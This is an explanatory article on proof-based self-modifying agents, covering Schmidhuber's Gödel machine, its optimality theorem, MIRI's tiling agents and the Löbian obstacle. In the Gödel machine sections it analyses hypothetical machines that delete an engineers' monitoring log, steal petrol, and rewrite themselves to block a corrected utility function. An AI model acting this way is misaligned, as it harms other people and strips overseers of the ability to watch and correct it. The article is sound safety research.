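# Proof-based self-modifying agents and provable AI safety

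## Self-rewriting programs, formal proof and the problem of trust

A proof-based self-modifying agent is a computer program that may rewrite its own code, or build another program to carry on its work, only after it has proved that the change is good. The proof must be formal, meaning a chain of logical steps that a machine can check. Two bodies of work make up most of the subject. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began one in 2003 with a design called the Gödel machine. The other is the research on "tiling agents" that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published from 2013 onwards.

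A running program can edit its own code as it can any other text. A pocket calculator changes the numbers in its memory but never its rules for adding them, whereas a self-modifying program can change its rules too. It might replace a slow sorting routine with a fast one, or replace the routine that decides which replacements to accept. It might also leave its own code alone and write a second program to do the job. Either way, the resulting program is its successor, and in self-modification the successor takes the original's place. A call for research partners, *seeking collaborators*, frames the underlying question more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another.

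### Why small errors matter over many rewrites

Interest in the question grew out of I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine as good as people at AI research repeatedly makes itself better at it until it far surpasses its makers. Researchers who wanted "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that humanity would approve of, therefore had to care whether those goals would survive every rewrite. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, the mathematician illustrated the danger of the wrong goals with a computer whose only goal is to calculate more digits of π, and which could use the atoms in human bodies to build more computers.

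Suppose that each rewrite carries an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake. The chance of surviving n rewrites is then 0.999^n, which is about 37% after 1,000 rewrites and about 0.0045% after 10,000. In general, a risk p per rewrite leaves a survival chance of roughly e^(−pn), so n rewrites are safe only if p is far smaller than 1/n. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, p has to be about one in 100 billion.

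No ordinary test can establish a figure that low. A test gate, a rule that accepts a change based on measured performance, would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to support it with 95% confidence. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter, and Fallenstein argued that they cannot. The designers want to know whether an early rewrite will still have the intended results once the system has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that beforehand.

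Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought that formal proof might do better. In a chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) gave the example of engineers who prove a chip design correct because they cannot patch 155 million transistors after manufacture. He wrote that a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. His 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* applied this idea to self-modification. A proof gate is a rule that accepts a change only when it comes with a checked proof that the change is good. If the axioms behind the proofs are true, each change made under this rule adds no new independent risk. Yudkowsky said he had no hope of absolute safety.

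The arithmetic is weak because it assumes that failures are independent. If the risk is still 0.1% per rewrite but all failures share one cause, so that either every rewrite is sound or every one is fatal, the chance of surviving 10,000 rewrites is 99.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, raised an objection of this kind in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post. He preferred to use martingales, a type of random process that can make failures depend on one another so that their total stays bounded over very long periods.

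Fallenstein worked out what that might mean. Let X be a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the current program, where 0 means an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose the program accepts only rewrites that do not lower the expected value of X. Because X never exceeds 1, the probability that it is above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value at that time, which is at least its value now. A program that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even though single rewrites may be risky. The risks must shrink over time, however, because a program that ran a 0.1% risk of catastrophe at every step would have to raise its score each time it survived to make up for the risk, and the score would soon reach its limit of 1.

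Another participant made the same point with numbers, noting that risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2%, however long the chain. Someone asked in reply what would make the risks fall. A later version of the program might find and repair an earlier mistake, such as a fault in a sorting routine, as programmers do. Repair is much less likely when the fault is in the code that judges rewrites, because that code may pass the fault as correct. Similarly, once a rewrite has altered the goal, the program judges later rewrites by the altered goal. Fallenstein thought the martingale condition was mostly a new description of the problem, because it came with no way to meet it. Steinhardt answered that a new description can suggest methods, such as a rule that a program may take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later ones.

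The objection refutes the claim that anything short of proof is bound to fail. The arithmetic rules out a steady, independent risk at every step, and proof is one way of avoiding that. Proof does this by correlating the errors. All the rewrites rest on the same axioms, so the risk that the axioms are false arises once for the whole chain. Steinhardt showed that other ways of avoiding a steady, independent risk are conceivable. Neither side could point to a working method for a program that rewrites itself without limit.

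### Formal systems and what they can prove about themselves

A formal system has a precise language, a fixed set of starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a system of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write n′ for the number after n, so that 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. Two of the axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + y′ = (x + y)′. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 then takes two steps:

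- 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, by the second axiom
- (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′, by the first

Further axioms cover multiplication and induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n′ has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

Checking such a proof requires only comparing strings of symbols, not understanding numbers. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the proof checker as a small, trusted program that verifies every step, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Finding proofs is much harder, and no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical statement. This difference makes a proof gate appealing, because the search for a rewrite can be as sophisticated and opaque as one likes, as long as the checker is simple and correct.

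A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. A system with the single axiom "7 is even" and no inference rules is consistent, since it cannot prove that 7 is not even, but it is not sound. An agent that acts on its proofs needs soundness, because a consistent system can still prove false statements.

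Because a proof is a string of symbols, a number can encode it, and Peano arithmetic can therefore express statements about proofs, including its own. Logicians write □φ, read "box φ", for the statement that the system has a proof of φ. With ⊥ standing for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, the statement ¬□⊥ (the symbol ¬ means "not") expresses that the system is consistent. To express that it is sound takes a whole collection of statements, one for each formula φ:

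□φ → φ

The soundness schema is the collection of all statements of the form "if this system proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ in the system's language. No single sentence can replace it, because Alfred Tarski proved that a language of this strength cannot define truth for its own sentences.

Two theorems limit what a system can prove about itself. Both apply to any formal system T that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. The older is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. In the notation used here, □ stands for provability in T, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove".

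If T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem extends this from contradictions to every statement. The system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ" only if it can also prove φ.

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The system can also prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is a contradiction, ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to the statement that no contradiction is provable.

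Mathematicians take Peano arithmetic to be sound, so they accept every line of its soundness schema as true. Löb's theorem shows that the system can prove a line only when it can prove φ anyway, in which case the assurance adds nothing. Andrew Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. If Peano arithmetic could prove the seemingly innocent claim that the hypothesis is true if provable, it could prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis was true. A stronger system, such as standard set theory, can prove the whole schema for Peano arithmetic, but it cannot prove its own.

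Let φ be "this action leads to a good outcome". To approve a successor without checking each of its actions, an agent with a proof gate must get from "the successor acts only when it has proved φ" to "the successor acts only when φ is true". If both reason in the same system, that step requires the soundness schema, "if φ is provable, then φ is true", which the system cannot prove in general. MIRI's researchers named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that standard logical models of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason once agents can reason about their own reasoning.

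### What a proof about a program establishes

Suppose a program switches a heater off whenever a sensor reads 24 degrees or more, and a proof shows that the room, cool at the start, never goes above 25. The proof assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual specifies and that the heater responds immediately to commands. It also assumes that the sensor errs by at most half a degree, and that the room warms by at most half a degree between readings and only while the heater is on. Finally, it needs a statement of the goal, "never above 25 degrees". If sunlight heats the room past 25 degrees, the theorem is still true, but the premise that the room warms only while the heater is on is false. If the room stores vaccines that spoil at 10 degrees, the goal is wrong even though the proof is correct, because staying below 25 degrees doesn't protect them.

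The hardware premises are the easiest to secure. Fallenstein conceded to MIRI that a cosmic ray can always flip a transistor, and proposed proving that the program behaves well on an ideal computer, then using error correction and probabilistic reasoning to make it extremely unlikely that the real computer departs from the ideal. On this view, a future AI would prove theorems about all its own components but would not use logic to reason about, say, chairs. It might prove only that an image-processing routine finishes within a certain number of steps, or that the routine works under assumptions that experience has confirmed in a great many cases.

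Premises about the wider world are harder to obtain. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argued that an agent can prove pure mathematics without observing anything, but that a proof about a goal in the world depends on assumed prior probabilities. He concluded that such proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Proof prevents risk from compounding only if every rewrite relies on the same premises. If each successor enters new surroundings and needs new assumptions about them, every step adds another chance of error, and the risk compounds as in the 0.999 calculation.

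### The main works and the kinds of evidence

Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931, and Löb published his theorem in 1955. Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* appeared in 2013, after workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. Fallenstein and Nate Soares surveyed the work that followed in a report on "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about successors more intelligent than oneself. MIRI's *New report* announced the survey in January 2015. Guaranteed safe AI, a programme that requires proofs about an AI system's effects on the world, dates from 2024.

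Four kinds of evidence bear on whether proof can make such systems safe. Theorems are certain within their premises and can show that a design is impossible, but most of them concern idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Experiments with self-rewriting programs show how real systems behave over the number of rewrites tested, but provide little evidence about rare failures in a much longer chain. Proofs about working chips and software show how much effort formal verification takes and which faults it misses, but those systems were not built to redesign themselves. Researchers' judgements are also evidence, and deserve the most weight when they go against the researchers' own programme.

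Fallenstein and Soares, of MIRI, thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but studied proof because it seemed the best available model of abstract reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He defended the work by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly with infinite computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of writing a program that plays well on a real machine. He acknowledged that the analogy might not hold for self-modifying AI.

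## The Gödel machine and its optimality theorem

The Gödel machine does not need infinite computing power, unlike the perfect chess player in Yudkowsky's analogy. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes software for an ordinary computer with limited memory and a limited lifetime. Schmidhuber said in a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, that such a machine can compute nothing that other computers cannot. The new part is the rule by which it changes its own code.

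Two routines share the processor. A problem solver deals with the outside world, reading inputs, sending outputs and collecting rewards. It can be any existing learning algorithm, and Schmidhuber assumed that it would be mediocre at first. A proof searcher looks for a program, called switchprog, that would rewrite the machine's software, and for a proof that running switchprog now is better than carrying on. Once it finds both, the machine runs switchprog. The rewrite may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both, so even the requirement to prove that a rewrite is better is not permanent.

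### The axioms

The searcher derives theorems from axioms stored in the machine's software. In Schmidhuber's notation, s(t) is the content of the machine's memory at cycle t, Env(t) is the state of the outside world, and T is the machine's last cycle. There are six kinds of axioms.

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory from one cycle to the next. In one example, the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one each cycle unless a jump is due.
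- Reward axioms attach a number to each event that counts as reward or punishment, such as a robot bumping into an obstacle. They also give the cost of every instruction and action.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond to the machine's outputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.
- Initial state axioms give the content of the memory at cycle 1, including the software itself.
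- Utility axioms define the goal.

The goal is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(τ) is the reward received at cycle τ, and "time" is the current cycle. E_μ is the expected value, given the current state of the memory and the world, when a probability distribution μ governs how the world responds. A designer who cares more about the worst case than the average can use a different formula.

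The machine does not know μ. Its environment axioms only place μ in a set M of possible distributions, which may range from all computable distributions to a single deterministic environment. A wide set is more likely to contain μ, but it also includes environments in which a given rewrite leads to disaster, and a proof that must hold throughout M has to account for them. A narrow set makes proofs easier but is more likely to exclude μ. Assigning a prior probability to each member of M eases this trade-off because unlikely disasters then count for little, but the prior is another assumption that may be false.

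The initial state axioms require the software to contain a description of itself. This looks circular because no text can contain a full copy of itself plus something more, but Schmidhuber answered that a program can include a routine that prints the whole program. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) spells out a construction of this type. The program consists of a body and a coded description of that body, and the body contains the routine that decodes the description to recover the full text.

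### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher tries out small programs, called proof techniques, that write the proofs. Besides ordinary arithmetic, a proof technique has six special instructions. It uses get-axiom(n) to add the nth axiom to the proof, and apply-rule(k, m, n) to add the result of applying the kth inference rule to lines m and n. To free memory, delete-theorem(m) removes a line. state2theorem(m, n) adds the contents of a stretch of memory to the proof as a line with a time label, which is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn what it does. A proof technique proposes a rewrite with set-switchprog(m, n), which copies a piece of scratch memory into switchprog. Finally, check() tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem about the current switchprog.

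Nothing else can alter the proof, so each line is an axiom, an observation or a valid inference, and verification becomes trivial. The target theorem has this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The time t₁ is a cycle in the near future, and switchbit is a single bit of memory, initially 0, that records whether the machine is to switch. The sign ⊕ means "with this change made", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) is the memory at t₁ with the bit set to 1. The left side is therefore the utility of running switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the utility of keeping the current software, which would continue working and searching for other rewrites.

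The formula names a definite time because checking a proof takes time, and a theorem about a past moment would no longer justify a switch. If check() finds a target theorem, it determines whether it can still act before t₁, and abandons the switch if it cannot. Otherwise it sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁ and hands control to switchprog. No other instruction can set switchbit or hand control to switchprog. Switchprog may then overwrite any memory except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

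Schmidhuber's easiest case is a machine that can earn reward just by pressing a lever. Its problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a general-purpose design by Marcus Hutter that must finish an enormous preparatory calculation before it acts. Suppose the machine runs for 1,000,000 cycles, the preparation would take longer than that, and each press takes two cycles and earns a reward of 1. At t₁ = 10,000, the machine has 990,000 cycles left. If a switchprog takes 100 cycles to install a lever-pressing loop, the machine would earn (990,000 − 100)/2 = 494,950.

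To prove the target theorem, the searcher has to compare this figure with the utility of continuing, which depends on rewrites it has not yet found. It can bound that utility without examining them one by one. If the axioms imply that finding and checking another proof takes at least 200 cycles, then continuing yields nothing for 200 cycles, and even perfect lever-pressing afterwards yields at most 989,800/2 = 494,900. Switching now yields more than that. The loop contains no proof searcher, so the machine will not rewrite itself again after switching.

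### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's theorem applies to every rewrite that the machine carries out after proving a target theorem. Given a utility function that a formula can express, and a consistent formal system, running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is short:

1. At t₁ the machine can either run switchprog or keep searching.
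2. The option of searching includes every switchprog that the searcher might find and run later, so its utility already takes them all into account.
3. If searching had at least as high a utility, the target theorem would be false and the system could not have proved it.
4. The system has proved it, so switching has the higher utility.

The optimality theorem concludes only that the target theorem, which the machine has already proved, is true. The substance of the result therefore depends on what the target theorem compares. Schmidhuber's rule compares the new program with the old one, including anything the old one might later rewrite itself into, rather than only with the old program as it behaves today, as a cruder rule would.

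Step 3 needs soundness, which in practice means that the axioms must be true. Zhang and colleagues repeat Schmidhuber's claim that consistency alone makes the proved comparison true, but it does not. Suppose the lever has come loose from its wire. According to the reward axioms, every press still earns 1. The axioms do not contradict each other, and the target theorem still follows from them, so the machine overwrites its problem solver and proof searcher with a loop that presses the disconnected lever for the rest of its life.

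False axioms can also make the system inconsistent. If an environment axiom implies that the next input will be 1 and state2theorem then records a 0, the proof contains a contradiction. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including the target theorem for any switchprog, so one false axiom could let the system justify any rewrite. A faulty memory chip could have the same effect by producing a value that the hardware axioms exclude.

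Schmidhuber recognized this problem and noted that an observation need not contradict a prediction whose probability is below 1. He thought the most realistic version might be a probabilistic machine, because all physical hardware makes errors. Such a machine's theorems hold only with a stated probability. This removes the contradiction, but each rewrite then carries a small risk, and independent risks compound over successive rewrites.

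The theorem also assumes that the utility function captures what its designers want, but the proof does not establish this. If the reward for pressing the lever was a mistake, the machine's switch to pressing it is still optimal in the sense of the theorem.

The chosen rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy, as Schmidhuber stated. The comparison excludes any program, however good, that the searcher would never find or never prove to be good. Suppose that another switchprog could install the same lever-pressing loop in 50 cycles instead of 100. It would earn 494,975, which is more than the 494,950 of the program that the machine runs. The machine is still right to switch, because waiting at least 200 cycles for the better program would lose more reward than that program would add.

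People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, given that the target theorem seems to concern only the next one. He answered that utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so if the next rewrite would lead to a ruinous one in ten years, the left side of the formula already includes that loss. He also saw no need for a separate proof about how well the machine improves its own way of improving, because this definition of utility collapses all such levels into one.

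This answer is correct if the target theorem is true, but it makes the theorem harder to prove. A lever-pressing loop never rewrites itself, so its future is easy to calculate. A successor that keeps a proof searcher will later accept rewrites that nobody has yet seen, and the present machine has to show that accepting them will turn out well. To do that, it must reason about the successor's proofs, and Löb's theorem may be an obstacle to such reasoning.

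Schmidhuber also allowed a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine may change itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not reduce utility as the formula measures it. A rewrite that deletes a feature the utility function does not count, such as a log that engineers use to follow the machine's activity, passes this test if making the change does not reduce utility in some other way. If deleting the log frees computing time that the machine can use to increase its utility, the rewrite can pass the strict test as well.

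### "Switch if better" and the asteroid

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected in their 2013 paper that "switch if better" need not be a globally optimal rule. They used the term meliorizer for an agent that starts from a default and accepts whatever it can show to be an improvement. In their example, an asteroid will hit the Earth in 30 days, and the machine's present software would do nothing about it. The searcher finds plan A, which has a 50% chance of deflecting the asteroid and uses every available rocket. With more searching it would find plan B, which has a 95% chance. A simple meliorizer launches the rockets because plan A is better than doing nothing, and plan B is then no longer possible.

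Schmidhuber's argument can answer this version of the objection. If the searcher is certain to find plan B within ten days, then continuing to search has a 95% chance of success, not zero. The target theorem for plan A is therefore false, and a sound system cannot prove it, so the machine keeps searching.

Suppose instead that the search for plan B would take 60 days. The asteroid would arrive first, so continuing the search is worth nothing and the machine launches plan A. That is the right decision for this machine, but one with a faster searcher would have had a far better chance of saving the Earth. The optimality theorem shows only that the machine does not pass up a better rewrite that its own search would have found in time. It does not guarantee that the initial searcher is any good.

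The comparison is harder when the machine cannot tell how long the search for something better will take. The lever example worked because the axioms put an upper limit on the reward any later program could obtain. Here the limit is a 100% chance of deflection, which is above plan A's 50%. Unless the machine can prove something about the likely results of its own search, it cannot prove whether plan A is better than waiting. It then keeps its present software, which does nothing, until the asteroid hits. Schmidhuber's comparison avoids the simple meliorizer's haste, but it requires the machine to prove a much harder theorem.

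The theorem can be easier to prove if the rewrite changes less. Schmidhuber described a machine whose goals include avoiding hunger. At 8.00 pm its fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove, using the relaxed target theorem, that leaving now is at least as good as staying at home. A rewrite that commits the machine only to leaving the house gives up little, because the machine can still improve the route on the way. Plan A can't be limited in this way if launching the rockets is irreversible.

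### Searching for the proof

The optimality theorem holds for any initial proof searcher. Schmidhuber proposed one called Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which adapts Leonid Levin's universal search. It begins by giving every proof technique w a prior probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions, a technique of l instructions can have the probability K^(−l), so that short techniques get most of the probability.

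BIOPS then works in phases. In phase i it runs every proof technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i), allows each one 2^i × P(w) steps, and clears the scratch memory after each run. Each phase doubles the time for the techniques already being tested and adds some less probable ones. Since the probabilities sum to at most 1, phase i takes no more than 2^i steps, and phases 1 to i together take no more than 2^(i+1) − 2. Clearing the memory may roughly double these figures.

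A technique with probability 2^(−10) that needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof gets 2^19 × 2^(−10) = 512 steps in phase 19, which is too few. In phase 20 it gets 1,024 and succeeds. By then BIOPS has used up to 2^21 − 2 steps, about 2.1 million, on all the techniques together. The table compares this with two less probable techniques that also need 1,000 steps each. The lengths are based on a language with 32 instructions, and the times are based on a billion steps per second.

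| Probability of the technique | Length in instructions | Phase in which it succeeds | Total steps, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 2 | 20 | 2.1 million | 2 milliseconds |
| 2^(−40) | 8 | 50 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 26 days |
| 2^(−100) | 20 | 110 | 2.6 × 10^33 | 8 × 10^16 years |

All three techniques are equally fast once they are running. They differ in how long BIOPS spends on other programs first, and that time grows by a factor of 32 with every additional instruction.

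Schmidhuber nevertheless proved that BIOPS has an "optimal order of complexity". If some technique w can prove theorems of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps, BIOPS needs at most a fixed multiple of f(k)/P(w) steps. The factor 1/P(w) does not depend on k, and O-notation ignores constant factors, so the search time is O(f(k)), the same order as using w from the start. For the three techniques in the table, the ignored factor is about a thousand, a trillion and 10^30. The theorem describes how the search time grows as the problems get harder, but it does not imply that the search will finish within the lifetime of the machine or even of the universe.

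Schmidhuber himself criticized earlier methods for their large constant slowdowns. Levin's universal search and Hutter's AIXI(t,l) are also optimal in order, but he estimated that their hidden constants are typically far more than 10^1000, and they can never reduce these constants because their search routines are fixed. A Gödel machine can reduce its own slowdown because its proof searcher is part of the code it may rewrite, and its utility function counts every cycle, so even a constant slowdown lowers utility. However, it has to find the first such improvement with the slow searcher it starts with.

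Engineers can shorten that first search by adding useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which theorems those should be. Engineers could also replace BIOPS with a modern theorem prover, since the optimality theorem does not depend on the choice. After the first success, the machine can use Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which spends half of its time on programs that begin with the most recently successful proof technique and the other half on fresh ones.

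Some target theorems should also be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Suppose the machine has 10^12 cycles left, the subroutine uses a tenth of them, and the rewrite takes 1,000. Doubling the speed saves 5 × 10^10 cycles, 50 million times as many as the rewrite takes. The machine only has to show which option has the higher utility, not calculate either value. Better rewrites that it might have found by waiting matter little, because the faster searcher can look for the same ones and will usually find them sooner. A full proof would still have to show that the subroutine gives the same results as before and that getting them earlier does no harm.

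At the other extreme, some environments and utility functions make it impossible to prove any target theorem, and the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, traced this limit to Gödel's incompleteness result and related theorems about what programs can decide. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a similar limit for any automatic check of improvements.

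Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, arguing that humans cannot do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But people adopt many improvements without proof, after trying them out. Schmidhuber's own earlier programs did the same, using the success-story algorithm to undo any self-modification that had not led to a faster flow of reward. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof requirement with a statistical one because proofs of higher utility are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. The Gödel machine gives up improvements that can be tested but not proved, in return for a guarantee that depends on its axioms being correct.

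### What the gate protects

The proof requirement also applies to changes in the goal. Schmidhuber argued that the machine could not install a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards for nothing, because it would first have to prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function. If the lever-pressing machine redefined each press as worth 1,000, it would not press the lever any more often, so by the old function it would gain nothing and lose the cycles that the rewrite takes.

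This protection is not absolute. Schmidhuber accepted that a machine might change its utility function if the new one were provably better by the standard of the old one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the machine can rewrite the memory that holds both the text of the axioms and the code that evaluates rewrites. Only the outcome of the proof search keeps them in place. They conclude that engineers can preserve a safety rule unconditionally only by enforcing it from outside, through hardware or another system that the program cannot alter.

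The protection also applies whatever the goal is. Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function", and his 2003 paper gives examples of where that can lead. In one, a robot needs a litre of petrol an hour and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. The axioms do not include anyone else's interests, so a rewrite that made the robot better at taking petrol from parked cars would count as an improvement. In another, a machine with 100 years to live spends the first ten building itself faster hardware from the physical resources around it. A third machine earns its reward by repeatedly stimulating a pleasure centre, and may delete most of its own software to do so more quickly.

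Suppose the engineers of the petrol robot notice what they left out and write a corrected utility function that forbids theft. Adopting the correction would shorten the robot's expected life, which counts as a loss under its current utility function, so a sound proof system could not prove the target theorem for that change. The system might well prove the target theorem for a rewrite that stops the engineers from installing the correction.

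## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot vouch for a successor's proofs

A successor that only presses a lever in a loop is easy to approve because it never proves anything. In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the harder case of a successor that, like its parent, acts on proofs. Their model has two agents, a parent A1 and a successor A0 that A1 may build. They share a goal, G, which an outcome either meets or misses. Each agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action leads to G. If A0 finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing, which gives the null outcome.

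Suppose A1 runs a dam above a town, and G is for the town to stay dry over the coming week. A0 would have a better weather model and could release water to farms that need it. In the null outcome, the gates stay shut and the farms get no water, but the reservoir has enough spare room for A1 to prove that the town stays dry.

### The parent's argument

Write b̄ for the statement "A0 takes action b", and □ for provability in T. To approve A0, A1 has to prove that the town will stay dry whatever A0 does. The obvious argument has six lines:

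1. A0 either does nothing or takes some action b.
2. If A0 does nothing, the town stays dry.
3. If A0 takes b, then A0 has found a proof in T that b leads to G. In symbols, b̄ → □(b̄ → G).
4. If T proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G. In symbols, □(b̄ → G) → (b̄ → G).
5. So if A0 takes b, the town stays dry.
6. So the town stays dry in every case, and A1 may build A0.

Lines 1 and 3 follow from A0's code, in which every instruction that moves a gate comes after a proof check. A1 can verify this without knowing which proofs A0 will find. Line 2 follows from facts about the reservoir, and lines 5 and 6 follow by ordinary logic. Only line 4, an instance of T's soundness schema, depends on T being sound.

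The engineers who built A1 relied on the same six lines when they approved it. Line 4 gave them no trouble because they believe that T is sound and reason about it from outside, whereas A1 has to reason within T. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares set out to let an agent justify a successor of its own design by the same argument that had justified the agent.

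### Deriving Löb's theorem

Whether A1 can prove line 4 depends on Löb's theorem. The proof of the theorem uses three facts about any system T that includes Peano arithmetic:

- If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ, because T can verify a finished proof.
- T proves □(ψ → χ) → (□ψ → □χ), because a proof of ψ and a proof of ψ → χ together make a proof of χ.
- T proves □ψ → □□ψ, which is the fact about finished proofs, stated and proved inside T.

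It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, the encoding of sentences as numbers makes it possible to construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ":

L ↔ (□L → φ)

This is the Löb sentence for φ. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of the following lines:

1. □L → □(□L → φ), because T proves that L implies □L → φ.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), by distributing the box over the inner implication.
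3. □L → □□L, by the third fact above.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
6. L, because line 5 is the statement to which L is equivalent.
7. □L, because T has now proved L.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The derivation does not depend on what φ means. It uses the assumption □φ → φ once, at line 5, and proves φ without any other assumption about φ.

In the dam example, let b be the action of opening every gate at once, and let φ be b̄ → G. If A1 could prove line 4 of its argument for b, T would also prove that the town stays dry if A0 opens every gate at once. A1 needs line 4 for every action A0 might take, so it can complete the argument only if T proves that all of them are harmless. Fallenstein and Soares found the same absurd result in a model with utilities, where an agent could approve its successor in this way only by proving that the successor's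 default behaviour was the worst possible.

A1 might try to exclude the disastrous action instead, by proving that A0 will never take it. A0 will not open all the gates unless T proves that doing so is safe, so A1 would have to show that T contains no such proof. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, so a system that fails to prove even one is consistent. A1 would therefore have proved within T that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this is possible only if T is inconsistent.

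T may well be sound, in which case A0 would never flood the town. But A1 cannot prove this by the argument above, so it does not build A0, and the only harm is that the farms go without A0's help. The danger arises if the designers add line 4 to T as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares point out that one can write down a system that includes its own soundness schema, but that every such system is inconsistent. A1 could then prove that opening all the gates is safe, and its rules would allow it to open them.

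### Weaker and weaker successors

A1 can prove line 4 if its own system is stronger than A0's. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T. An agent that reasons in T+1 can complete the six-line argument for a successor that reasons in T, but that successor cannot do the same for an agent like itself. To allow two generations of successors, the designers can start with T+2, which is T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1. Fallenstein and Soares gave the example of an agent that starts seven levels above standard set theory. It can rewrite itself only seven times by this argument, because it loses one level each time.

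The count still runs out if the first agent starts at infinity. T+ω has the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on, for every finite number. An agent using T+ω can approve a successor that uses T+n for any finite n, but not one that uses T+ω itself. Once it picks an n, the count runs down as before. Mathematicians can continue the series with T+ω+1 and much further, but every descending sequence of these indices, called ordinals, ends after finitely many steps.

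Designers must also take more on faith when they use the stronger systems. Fallenstein and Soares note that their whole series of systems above set theory is consistent if a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" exists. This is an infinite set so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists.

The countdown can be made long enough that it hardly matters in practice. A designer can write "start at T+n with n = 10^100" in a single line, and an agent that rewrote itself a billion times a second would need 10^91 seconds to use up the levels. The more serious defect is that the agent must reject any successor that reasons as well as it does, for a reason unrelated to the goal. For example, two identical dam controllers could not approve each other. The problem affects even an agent that never changes its code, because Fallenstein and Soares's model counts whatever program runs at the next moment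 as a successor. Later constructions avoid the countdown by restricting what the agents need to prove or by weakening the guarantee.

### Three principles that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff traced the obstacle to three principles that each seem reasonable. The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that a parent need not foresee its successor's exact actions. Anyone who could always predict a chess champion's next move could play as well as the champion. Similarly, if a parent could predict everything a cleverer successor would do, it would have little reason to build it.

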